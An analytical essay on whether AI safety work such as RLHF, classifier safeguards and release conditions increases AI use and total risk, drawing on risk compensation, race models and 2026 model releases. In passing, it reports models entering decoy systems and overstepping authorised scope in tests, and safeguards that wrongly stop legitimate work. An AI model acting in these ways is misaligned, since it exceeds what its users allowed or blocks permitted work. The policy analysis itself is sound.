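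OpenAI's 2022 experiment with InstructGPT, a version of its language model GPT-3, roughly fits this description. Contractors wrote sample answers for the model to imitate and ranked its outputs to train the reward model. Raters preferred answers from an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) to those from the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. Reinforcement learning for the largest InstructGPT model took less than 2 percent as much computing as training GPT-3. Scores on some standard language tests fell, and the researchers limited the loss by mixing ordinary text prediction into the training. The experiment is strong evidence that RLHF made the model more useful, but gives little sign that the model became more capable.

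### Why safety researchers developed it

Paul Christiano, first author of the 2017 paper that prototyped RLHF, worked on alignment, the part of AI safety that tries to make systems do what people intend. In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023), he says he wanted to study more ambitious methods, such as debate, in which AI systems argue in front of a human judge. Like RLHF, those methods require a system to learn from expensive human judgements, and before 2017 most researchers he spoke to thought this was impractical.

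Christiano regarded RLHF as a "basic solution" that would make it easier to work on harder problems, according to *Open problems and fundamental limitations of RLHF*. He thought researchers would learn more about how it might fail by building it and watching than by arguing. He tried an early version on language models in 2017, but it did not look promising enough to scale up. His OpenAI colleague Geoffrey Irving started a larger team in 2018, and Christiano took it over after Irving left for DeepMind. Some team members later started putting the results into products, and a separate team eventually took over that work.

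### Whether it hastened ChatGPT

OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chatbot trained with RLHF, in November 2022. By January it had an estimated 100 million monthly users, and Google and Microsoft were competing to catch up. Critics in the safety community argued that alignment researchers had helped start a race they wanted to avoid.

Christiano replied that RLHF had mattered little to the business so far. He thought ChatGPT would have had a very similar effect if OpenAI had instead trained it to imitate good conversations. In his view, it succeeded because it was free and easy to use, and few people had noticed how good language models had become. He thought they would have noticed by the release of the next model, GPT-4, at the latest. He also expected other researchers to develop RLHF once it became commercially important. His defence therefore compares what happened with a world in which a similar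 product appears slightly later, with or without RLHF.

The most persistent critic in the comments assumed that RLHF had no good substitute, because imitation would have required much more painstaking work on the training data and given developers less control over the kind of controversial answers that had ruined earlier chatbots. No capabilities-focused laboratory had set up RLHF except OpenAI and Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees founded. Christiano named John Schulman, whose team he thought had built ChatGPT, as someone who would have done the work anyway. The critic answered that Schulman also cared about safety and might have stopped if others had warned him about the commercial effect.

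Two comparisons offer evidence on whether imitation was good enough, but neither is conclusive. OpenAI trained text-davinci-002 to imitate outputs that human reviewers had rated highly, and trained text-davinci-003 against a reward model. Christiano considered text-davinci-003 a real but modest improvement. However, OpenAI used human ratings to train both models, so comparing them does not show how a product would have done without any human feedback. The critic pointed instead to Microsoft's erratic Bing chatbot, Sydney, which Microsoft had reportedly trained without RLHF. That report was a guess, and other commenters thought Microsoft might just have trained Sydney badly.

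#### How much time was at stake

The critic estimated that ChatGPT had increased investment in AI by about $10 billion and attributed at least half of its impact to RLHF. Total investment in 2023 was perhaps $200 billion to $500 billion, so the increase was 2 to 5 percent. Christiano thought an increase of this size would make AI systems with general human-level ability arrive one or two weeks sooner, or less than a week sooner if it lasted only a year. He guessed that without the ChatGPT release, such systems would arrive one to four weeks later. The critic estimated 8 to 16 weeks, because much of the new money would go directly towards such systems and competition might have intensified.

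These are guesses that nobody can test by rerunning events, but even the critic's figure is less than four months. Both sides thought the number of companies that joined the race could matter more than the direct gain in time.

In a related forum discussion, Christiano estimated how much safety research as a whole speeds up AI progress. If 10 percent of AI researchers worked on safety and ignored side effects on capabilities, he expected them to speed up overall progress by less than 1 percent. He estimated that even 10 percent more researchers working directly on capabilities would speed it up by only about 3 percent, because many would duplicate one another's work and progress also depends on computing power. Safety researchers would add less because speed is not their aim. Christiano called this a rough argument to check against particular cases. Even if it is right about safety research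 in general, it could be wrong about RLHF, since one very successful method could account for most of the acceleration.

Christiano thought safety-minded researchers had sped up AI much more by helping to train large models such as GPT-3. They did this deliberately, so it was not a by-product of safety work.

#### Whether replacement excuses the harm

One commenter argued that if other people would have developed RLHF anyway, Christiano's work made no difference, good or bad. Christiano answered that doing something sooner matters. It does, but an earlier start can bring forward the harm as well as the benefit. His defence is strongest if safety researchers began learning from RLHF years early, while companies adopted it no sooner than they would have otherwise. That is plausible for the first papers but harder to believe of InstructGPT, which OpenAI built for its customers less than a year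 before ChatGPT.

He also proposed weighing the two effects against each other:

value = safety progress − X × acceleration

Christiano compared a project that produces 10 units of safety and 1 of capability with one that produces 1 unit of safety and no capability. The first is better if fewer than 9 units of safety make up for one unit of capability. An opponent in the discussion preferred a stricter rule, that safety researchers should measurably avoid advancing general capabilities. He feared that researchers under commercial pressure would otherwise find reasons to classify any useful work as safety research.

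That opponent did not count commercial value as a capability. By his definition, most work on making models resist deliberate attacks doesn't advance capabilities, because it doesn't improve the models' general accuracy. Christiano objected that unreliability keeps companies from using AI in many products, so a more robust model is worth more. The opponent agreed that people are more likely to deploy a system they consider safe, but thought this sped up AI development very little compared with direct work on capabilities. In 2026, two companies made safeguards an explicit condition for releasing their strongest models.

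### One Anthropic model, two sets of safeguards

In April 2026 Anthropic limited access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that was very good at finding and exploiting software flaws, to a small group of organisations that defend or maintain important software. It said it hoped to offer similar abilities to everyone once its safeguards could reliably prevent misuse. In June Anthropic judged the safeguards "robust enough for a general release" and launched Claude Fable 5. A restricted version, Claude Mythos 5, used the same underlying model with some safeguards lifted. Anthropic later suspended access to both and then restored it.

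The main safeguard is a set of classifiers, separate AI systems that detect risky requests. When they detect one about hacking or biology, for example, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead of Fable 5. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), Opus 4.8 lacks the reasoning ability to complete the high-risk requests. The classifiers allowed Anthropic to sell Fable 5 to the public. In Anthropic's early data, more than 95 percent of sessions involved no switch to Opus 4.8, and in those sessions Fable 5 performed about as well as Mythos 5.

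Anthropic also chose safeguards that it could finish quickly. It launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked, then reduced these interventions by about 85 percent in August. In *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), it says that waiting for more precise filters would have delayed general access "by weeks or months". It also hid some safeguards from users, because visible ones take longer to make robust. The company apologized for hiding them and called it "the wrong tradeoff", in a statement quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2026).

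The pattern continued in September with Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which have identical weights (the numbers a model learns in training). Anyone can use Fable 5.1, but only people and organisations that Anthropic has vetted can use Mythos 5.1 directly. Mythos 5.1 also powers a security product for all of Anthropic's enterprise customers, so the restriction covers only direct use of the model.

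Since the weights are identical, the difference in safeguards cannot have made Fable 5.1 more capable or changed any harmful tendencies in the underlying model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) raised its estimate of catastrophic risk due to misaligned behaviour from "very low" to "low", citing uncertainty after recent incidents in cybersecurity tests. Anthropic still released the model. The filters address misuse by customers but do much less to stop a model from exceeding its instructions on its own.

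Safeguards can also put customers off. Anthropic requires all traffic on models of this class to be stored for 30 days so that it can investigate attacks. Techzine, a trade publication, claims that many large companies refused to use Fable 5 because of its data retention rules. With the September release, Anthropic adjusted its safety interventions and added privacy protections for businesses (Axios, *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards*, 2026).

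### OpenAI's decisions on Astra

OpenAI wrote down its condition for releasing models before it had a model that fully tested that condition. Under the April 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI does not deploy a model with "High" capability in a dangerous area until safeguards have sufficiently minimised the risk. For "Critical" capability, it also requires safeguards during development.

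On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that a coming model, Astra, would reach the Critical level of cyber capability. Eleven days later, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) described work on monitoring, alignment and containment throughout training. On 1 September, OpenAI concluded in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra had reached the Critical level. With the right tools and access, the model could find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

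OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra within days. OpenAI's *Safety overview* calls it the most capable model the company had ever broadly deployed. Only a small group of testers received the advanced cybersecurity functions at first. The National CIO Review's *OpenAI’s Astra Model Reaches ‘Critical’ Cybersecurity Level* reports that, in OpenAI's own tests, Astra refused 91.5 percent of prohibited cyber requests when testers tried to get around its safeguards, compared with 59 percent for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. However, a more capable model can do more damage with each request it fails to refuse.

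OpenAI also tested whether the models would stray from difficult tasks into systems they were not allowed to use. Without its usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to enter decoy systems in 56 percent of comparable tests, while Astra stayed within its task. This improvement matters to customers as well as to safety, because a company is unlikely to trust an agent that breaks into other systems. However, Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that the added safeguards may wrongly flag legitimate activity and slow or stop a task, even one unrelated to cybersecurity.

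In late September, Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within the scope its users had authorised. If an alignment method fixes this and OpenAI then releases the model, the method will have lowered the risk of each task but greatly increased the number of tasks people give the model, much as an efficient engine lowers fuel use per kilometre but increases driving.

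### Which effects the evidence supports

| Case | Greater capability | Greater usefulness | Condition for release | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF in InstructGPT and ChatGPT | Little sign of it | Strong for InstructGPT | Disputed for ChatGPT | OpenAI's published experiment, and argument about what would have happened otherwise |
| Filters on Fable 5 and 5.1 | None, since the restricted versions use the same models | Reduced by false alarms | Met, according to Anthropic | Anthropic's documents, with some outside testing |
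| Safeguards on GPT-6 Astra | No evidence | Better at staying on task, but with interruptions | Met, according to OpenAI | OpenAI's statements and test results |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | Not applicable | Not applicable | Not met | Press reports about internal tests |

Customers liked how RLHF changed a model's answers, so even a company unconcerned with safety had reason to use it. Few customers want a filter that sends their question to a weaker model, so the filter's commercial value to Anthropic comes almost entirely from the release it permits. That value depends on Anthropic keeping to its condition for release.

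Outsiders have checked parts of the safety claims. Before Fable 5's launch, an external programme that paid people to find weaknesses found no universal way around the filters in more than 1,000 hours of testing, though the UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief test. For Fable 5.1, Anthropic commissioned checks by two outside organisations and automated testing by the company Gray Swan, according to ITPro's *Anthropic says Claude Fable 5.1 ‘sets a new standard for coding’*. But Anthropic ran most of the evaluations of the 5.1 models itself. At OpenAI, a group of the company's own leaders oversees the framework and recommends which safeguards a model needs.

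None of this testing shows what the companies would have done without the safeguards. Anthropic's conduct is better evidence than its statements, since it kept Mythos Preview from the public for about two months when it could have been selling it. But safety may not have been the only reason. Mythos Preview cost more than twice as much to use as Fable 5, and Anthropic warned that limited capacity might restrict subscribers' access even to Fable 5, so a shortage of computing power could also have delayed a general release. OpenAI's decision on GPT-6.1 Astra would be stronger evidence that a safety condition can stop a release, because the company had already planned a date, but only if the reported test failures were the real reason. OpenAI could help outsiders judge that by publishing the results.

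## When safer AI leads to more AI use and more total risk

When a safety method leads a company to release an AI model more widely, the effect on total harm depends on the same kind of comparison as with an efficient engine:

total harm = harm per use × number of uses

Safety work increases total harm when use grows by a larger factor than harm per use falls. Suppose an AI system causes $2 of harm per use and people use it 100 million times a year, so total harm is $200 million a year. A safety method halves the harm to $1 per use, and use triples. Total harm rises by half, to $300 million a year. If use had doubled instead, total harm would have stayed the same.

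Economists can use the rebound formula to estimate how much use of an energy service will grow, because a more efficient machine automatically makes the service cheaper. Making an AI system safer has no fixed effect on its price, but it can increase use because customers trust the system more or because the developer releases it more widely. It can also lead developers to build more powerful and dangerous systems, in which case harm per use falls by less than the safety researchers expected.

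### A catastrophe that can happen only once

Multiplying works for harms that add up, such as bad medical advice or deleted files. Many people who work on AI safety worry more about a single irreversible event, such as humans permanently losing control of AI systems. If every use has the same small probability p of causing it, independently of the others, the risk over N uses is

risk = 1 − (1 − p)^N ≈ 1 − e^(−pN)

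If pN is 0.1, the risk of catastrophe is 9.5 percent, and halving p while tripling N raises it to 13.9 percent. If pN is 3, the risk is 95 percent, and the same changes raise it only to 98.9 percent. The break-even point is the same as for ordinary harm, but extra use adds less risk when catastrophe is already close to certain.

Copies of one AI model are not independent, though, because they share the same flaws. Suppose only a flawed model can cause the catastrophe, and the model has the flaw with probability q. If p is now the chance that a flawed model causes the catastrophe on any one use, then

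risk = q × (1 − e^(−pN))

In the table, safety work cuts q from 20 to 10 percent, and use triples.

| Use before the safety work | Risk before | Risk after |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow (pN = 0.1) | 1.9 percent | 2.6 percent |
| Wide (pN = 3) | 19.0 percent | 10.0 percent |

With wide use, a flawed model would almost certainly cause the catastrophe anyway, so the extra use adds little risk and the lower chance of a flaw nearly halves the total. The extra use adds more risk than the lower chance of a flaw removes when use is narrow. If the safety work also halved p, the narrow-use risk would fall to 1.4 percent. The argument that safety work backfires is therefore weakest when the work lowers the chance that a widely used model has the flaw.

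The number of uses may also be the wrong measure of risk. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, separates the danger of having a model in use, which accumulates every month, from the danger of training a stronger model whose properties nobody yet knows. Customers affect the danger from training only indirectly, for example by paying for the next model. None of these probabilities comes from data, and *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) points out that nobody has measured how much safety research lowers the hazard.

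### What happened when cars became safer

Risk compensation means taking more risk, or using something more, because it has become safer. In the best-known study, published in 1975, the economist Sam Peltzman examined the safety equipment, such as seat belts, that American law had required in new cars since the 1960s. Engineering studies implied that road deaths would have been about 20 percent higher without the equipment. Peltzman concluded that more dangerous driving had cancelled almost all of this benefit. His data over time suggested fewer deaths inside cars but more pedestrian deaths and more non-fatal accidents.

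Later research has mostly found much smaller effects and does not support Peltzman's near-complete offset as a general rule. Alma Cohen and Liran Einav reported in 2003 that seat belt use in the United States reduced total road deaths, though by less than the government had estimated. They found no significant sign that belts made people drive carelessly. However, drivers may take years to notice that their cars are safer, so studies of the period just after a new rule can miss some compensation.

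Two studies of NASCAR, the American stock car racing series, found much stronger evidence that drivers took more risks in safer cars. Racing drivers have more to gain from risk than commuters do, because going slightly faster may win them a race, while reckless driving saves a commuter only a few minutes. Compensation is likely to be larger when people have a lot to gain from extra risk and fear of an accident is what holds them back. Companies competing to build the most capable AI system may be more like racing drivers than commuters.

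### The safety-performance tradeoff

Robert Trager, Paolo Bova, Nicholas Emery-Xu, Eoghan Stafford and Allan Dafoe modeled this competition in a 2022 working paper, *Welfare Implications of Safety-Performance Tradeoffs in AI Safety Research*. According to Modeling Cooperation, which worked with Trager to turn the model into a web app, each developer chooses a combination of safety and performance. Higher performance makes the developer more likely to beat its rivals but makes a disaster more likely. A safety breakthrough lets developers reach any given performance at lower risk, and they can keep the extra safety or trade some of it for more performance.

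A simplified version with two developers shows why they might exchange all of it. Let x and y be their performance levels and k the danger per unit of performance. The first developer's expected payoff is

x/(x + y) × e^(−k(x + y))

The fraction is the developer's chance of winning, and the other term is the chance that neither developer causes a disaster. Each developer does best by choosing a performance of 1/(2k) when the other does the same. Halving the danger, k, therefore doubles performance and leaves the risk of disaster at 63 percent. This pattern holds until the developers reach the highest performance that current technology allows, which is 10 in the table.

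| Danger per unit of performance (k) | Performance of each developer | Risk of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 5 | 63 percent |
| 0.05 | 10 | 63 percent |
| 0.025 | 10 | 39 percent |
| 0.0125 | 10 | 22 percent |

Modeling Cooperation reports the same pattern for the full model. Small safety advances can fail to make the world safer, but larger ones help once developers cannot gain much more performance. Oddly, this implies that safety research is most reliably useful when developers care little about safety, because they already push performance to the limit and cannot trade added safety for more of it. The result would be weaker if the safety research itself raised that limit by improving capabilities as a side effect.

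Total risk can also rise in the model, but only if the safety advance applies at every level of performance and a particular formula determines who wins. Modeling Cooperation considers this highly unlikely in practice.

#### When developers can choose not to deploy

Backfire is easier to produce if a developer can decide that a system is too dangerous to use at all. Suppose a single developer chooses capability C and values the outcome at

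(C + w) × e^(−C/S)

where S is the amount of safety knowledge and w is how much better the world without the system is than a disaster. The best choice is C = S − w, or zero if S is less than w. Let w be 10. With S at 10, the developer deploys nothing and there is no risk. With S at 20, it chooses a capability of 10 and accepts a 39 percent risk. With S at 40, it chooses 30 and accepts 53 percent. If 30 is the most it can achieve, raising S to 100 brings the risk down to 26 percent. Aviation is a familiar example of the same pattern. If aeroplanes still crashed as often as the first prototypes, almost nobody would fly and there would be few crashes. Safer planes made mass air travel possible, and later improvements made each flight much safer.

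*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a preliminary draft, finds a similar pattern for two rival states that can deploy a technology now or wait until they understand it better. In one example, both states avoid the most powerful available version if the chance that deploying it causes a disaster is above about 20 percent. Between 17 and 20 percent, they deploy it if the state that is behind catches up. Below 17 percent, they deploy it throughout the race. Lowering the chance from 21 to 16 percent therefore raises the total risk, although further reductions lower it. The increase occurs even when the states settle on the least risky behaviour that is stable between them.

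When rivals are more hostile, they accept more danger in deploying powerful versions, so a safety improvement is less likely to change their behaviour and more likely to reduce total risk. Hostility itself never lowers the risk in the model. Stafford and his co-authors suggest that researchers should sometimes hold back small safety advances until they have larger ones, or make a less powerful version safer so that states choose it instead. Holding results back is risky because nobody knows where the thresholds are for a real technology.

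### Recent models of the AI race

In the two-firm model in *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), firms stop developing a technology when the chance of disaster from continuing outweighs the percentage gain in profit. The danger in this model comes from developing the technology rather than using it, and once firms stop, they don't restart.

Suppose continuing to develop more capable AI raises profit by 10 percent a year, and the yearly hazard starts at zero and rises by 2 percentage points each year. The firms stop after five years, with a total risk of 22 percent. If safety research halves the hazard at every stage, they stop after ten years, with a total risk of 39 percent. The research nearly doubles the total risk because the firms continue to more dangerous stages. But if profit stopped growing after five years, the firms would stop then, and the same research would cut the total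 risk to 12 percent. Whether the research raises or lowers total risk therefore depends on how long greater capability remains profitable.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) presents a later model that is more favourable to safety research. In it, AI causes no disaster below a certain level of capability, the safety threshold, which rises steadily as safety research and institutions improve. Firms can race past the threshold or pace themselves to stay level with it. Faster safety progress makes pacing easier to sustain because firms don't have to wait as long. But even very fast progress does not rule out racing in this model, and a lower hazard above the threshold makes racing more attractive. Research that raises the threshold and research that reduces the hazard above it can therefore have opposite effects on firms' behaviour.

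Gan models three companies racing through a period in which AI takes over AI research. The model starts from an assumed 75 percent risk of catastrophe, taken from a scenario by the AI Futures Project. If every company devotes 25 percent of its computing power to safety research instead of 5 percent, the risk falls to 53.6 percent. If the companies instead slow to a common pace, it falls to 4.1 percent. Gan leaves customers out of the companies' payoffs, so the model cannot show whether safer products would attract more use.

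### Whether developers are holding back

All these forms of risk compensation occur only if developers give up some performance for safety. People in forum debates about AI safety often object that developers don't make this trade-off, and that if they are already going as fast as they can, better safety cannot make them go faster.

Some research on races supports this objection. In the model of *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a catastrophe hurts every competitor, whoever causes it, so it doesn't affect the decision about whether to move first. The danger therefore does little to restrain the race, and reducing it would do little to speed the race up. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) tested whether people choosing between safe and unsafe development respond mainly to the risk or to their position in the race,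 and found that falling behind pushed them towards unsafe choices. If position matters more than risk to real companies too, a safety advance would change their behaviour less than the tradeoff model predicts.

The objection has weakened in 2026 because Anthropic and OpenAI have both held back models on safety grounds, according to the companies themselves or press reports. If fear of an accident was the real reason, better safeguards can lead companies to release models they would otherwise hold back.

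Safety research can also give reckless companies an advantage. Cautious companies may slow down to adopt every new safeguard, while reckless ones ignore the safeguards and take the lead. Total risk could then rise even though the safeguards work. This argument assumes that safeguards cost a company more than they earn it, which is not true of safeguards that customers like. Regulation that required every company to adopt the safeguards would remove the problem.

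However, some safety research reveals danger instead of reducing it. A test that shows a model is more dangerous than its developer thought gives the developer a reason to be more careful. Such research also helps competitors agree on how dangerous a system is, which makes the most optimistic company less likely to go ahead alone. Risk compensation is a concern for research that makes systems safer, and especially for research that makes them look safer than they are.

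### Whether demand for AI is elastic

If AI becomes safer and cheaper to use at the same time, how much its use grows depends partly on how customers respond to the lower price. According to Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025*, the price of matching GPT-3.5's performance on a standard knowledge test fell from $20 per million tokens (the pieces of text that a model reads and writes) in November 2022 to $0.07 in October 2024. Google said in May 2025 that it was processing more than 480 trillion tokens a month, about 50 times as many as a year earlier. AI companies' revenue also grew, so customers spent more in total even though the same performance became cheaper.

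The models improved as prices fell, which would have attracted more customers at any price. Rising spending is therefore weaker evidence of an elasticity above 1 than it would be if the product had stayed the same. If the price halves and use rises sixfold, attributing the whole increase to the lower price gives an elasticity of about 2.6. But if better models alone would have tripled use, the lower price accounts only for a doubling, and the elasticity is 1.

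Tokens are also a poor measure of how much service people get. Newer models often write long chains of reasoning before they answer, so one question can use many more tokens. Companies add AI to existing products, such as web search, for people who never asked for it and pay nothing extra. A better estimate would come from a price cut on a model that otherwise stays the same, comparing its customers with those of similar models.

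*The Systemic Environmental Risks of Artificial Intelligence* (Schön, Hoffmann and Becker, 2025) reports that the cost of training leading models has grown about 2.4-fold a year since 2016. Google's emissions were 51 percent higher in 2024 than in 2019, even though its operations had become more efficient and it bought renewable power. These figures show that growth in computing has outpaced efficiency, but like the Scottish iron figures, they don't show that efficiency caused the growth.

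#### How customers respond to safety

Even if demand is very sensitive to price, it may respond little to safety. Suppose a customer pays $1 for a task and expects the model's mistakes to cost another 5 cents on average. Halving the mistakes lowers the full cost from $1.05 to $1.025, or about 2.4 percent. With an elasticity of 2, use rises by about 5 percent and total harm falls by about 48 percent. Safety improvements can backfire in this way only if mistakes make up a large share of the customer's full cost, as they might in medicine or law.

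In US survey data from September 2023 to February 2024, Kathryn Bonney and colleagues found that businesses' most common reason for not using AI was that they thought it did not apply to their work. This suggests that doubts about usefulness limited adoption more than concerns about safety did, but the survey predates the AI agents that can now damage files or enter other systems. Customers also have little reason to consider the risk of a global catastrophe when they choose a product, since one customer's decision hardly changes it.

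Safeguards can also reduce demand, as the data retention rules for Claude Fable 5 reportedly did. The stronger evidence that safeguards increase use comes from developers' release decisions, because a release can take a model from a few testers to millions of users at once.

### Where the comparison with energy breaks down

A driver who buys a more efficient car and drives further does not pay for the climate damage unless fuel is taxed. In AI, by contrast, customers suffer much of the harm from an unreliable product, so the company has a commercial reason to make it more reliable. In forum debates, critics of the tradeoff model have pointed out that people pay more for safe cars and baby products, so competition can increase safety. Dafoe replied that he meant the safety of the developer and perhaps the world, not the buyer. But companies have much weaker incentives to prevent a catastrophe.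 In Gan's model, each of the three companies counts only a third of the hazard it adds, and none counts losses to the public.

A binding cap on emissions stops rebound from raising the emissions it covers, but AI has no equivalent. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed in September 2026, provides for safety controls and audits but does not limit how fast they develop AI. A company's own release conditions are more like a fuel-economy standard, because they limit the risk of each model rather than the total. If a company releases any model with an estimated catastrophe risk below 1 percent, it can use a safety advance to release a more capable model at the same risk. Ten models close to that limit would carry a combined risk of almost 10 percent if their risks were independent. The AI Futures Project's scenario includes something closer to a cap, in which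 outside assessors estimate each company's risk and the government limits it. The project judges that this would cut the risk from 75 to about 40 percent.

Extra use also brings benefits, as extra warmth does for a household with a better boiler. In the example at the start of this section, each of the 200 million additional uses causes $1 of harm. They are worthwhile overall if their average benefit is more than $1, although the harm may fall on people who don't benefit. The calculation is much harder for an irreversible catastrophe, because a small increase in its probability could outweigh very large everyday benefits. The answer then depends more on how people value the lives of future generations than on any estimate of demand.

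Finally, safety researchers may do little to raise or lower total risk if developers would have done the same work anyway. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) gives the example of models that reason step by step in text. They perform better and are easier to oversee, so companies have reason to build them even if they care only about performance. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022) recommends that safety research improve safety by more than would happen by default and avoid advancing general capabilities. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024) examines what companies are likely to research themselves and treats possible harm from the research as a separate question for funders.

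The research that companies are least likely to do can have the largest effect on both safety and use. A company that stops its own chatbot from producing offensive answers keeps most of the benefit, so it would probably do that work without outside help. General theory about how to control very capable systems would help every company, so each has less reason to pay for it. If outside researchers solve such a problem, they may prevent a catastrophe that companies would have caused, but they may also remove the last obstacle to releasing a system that still has other dangerous flaws.
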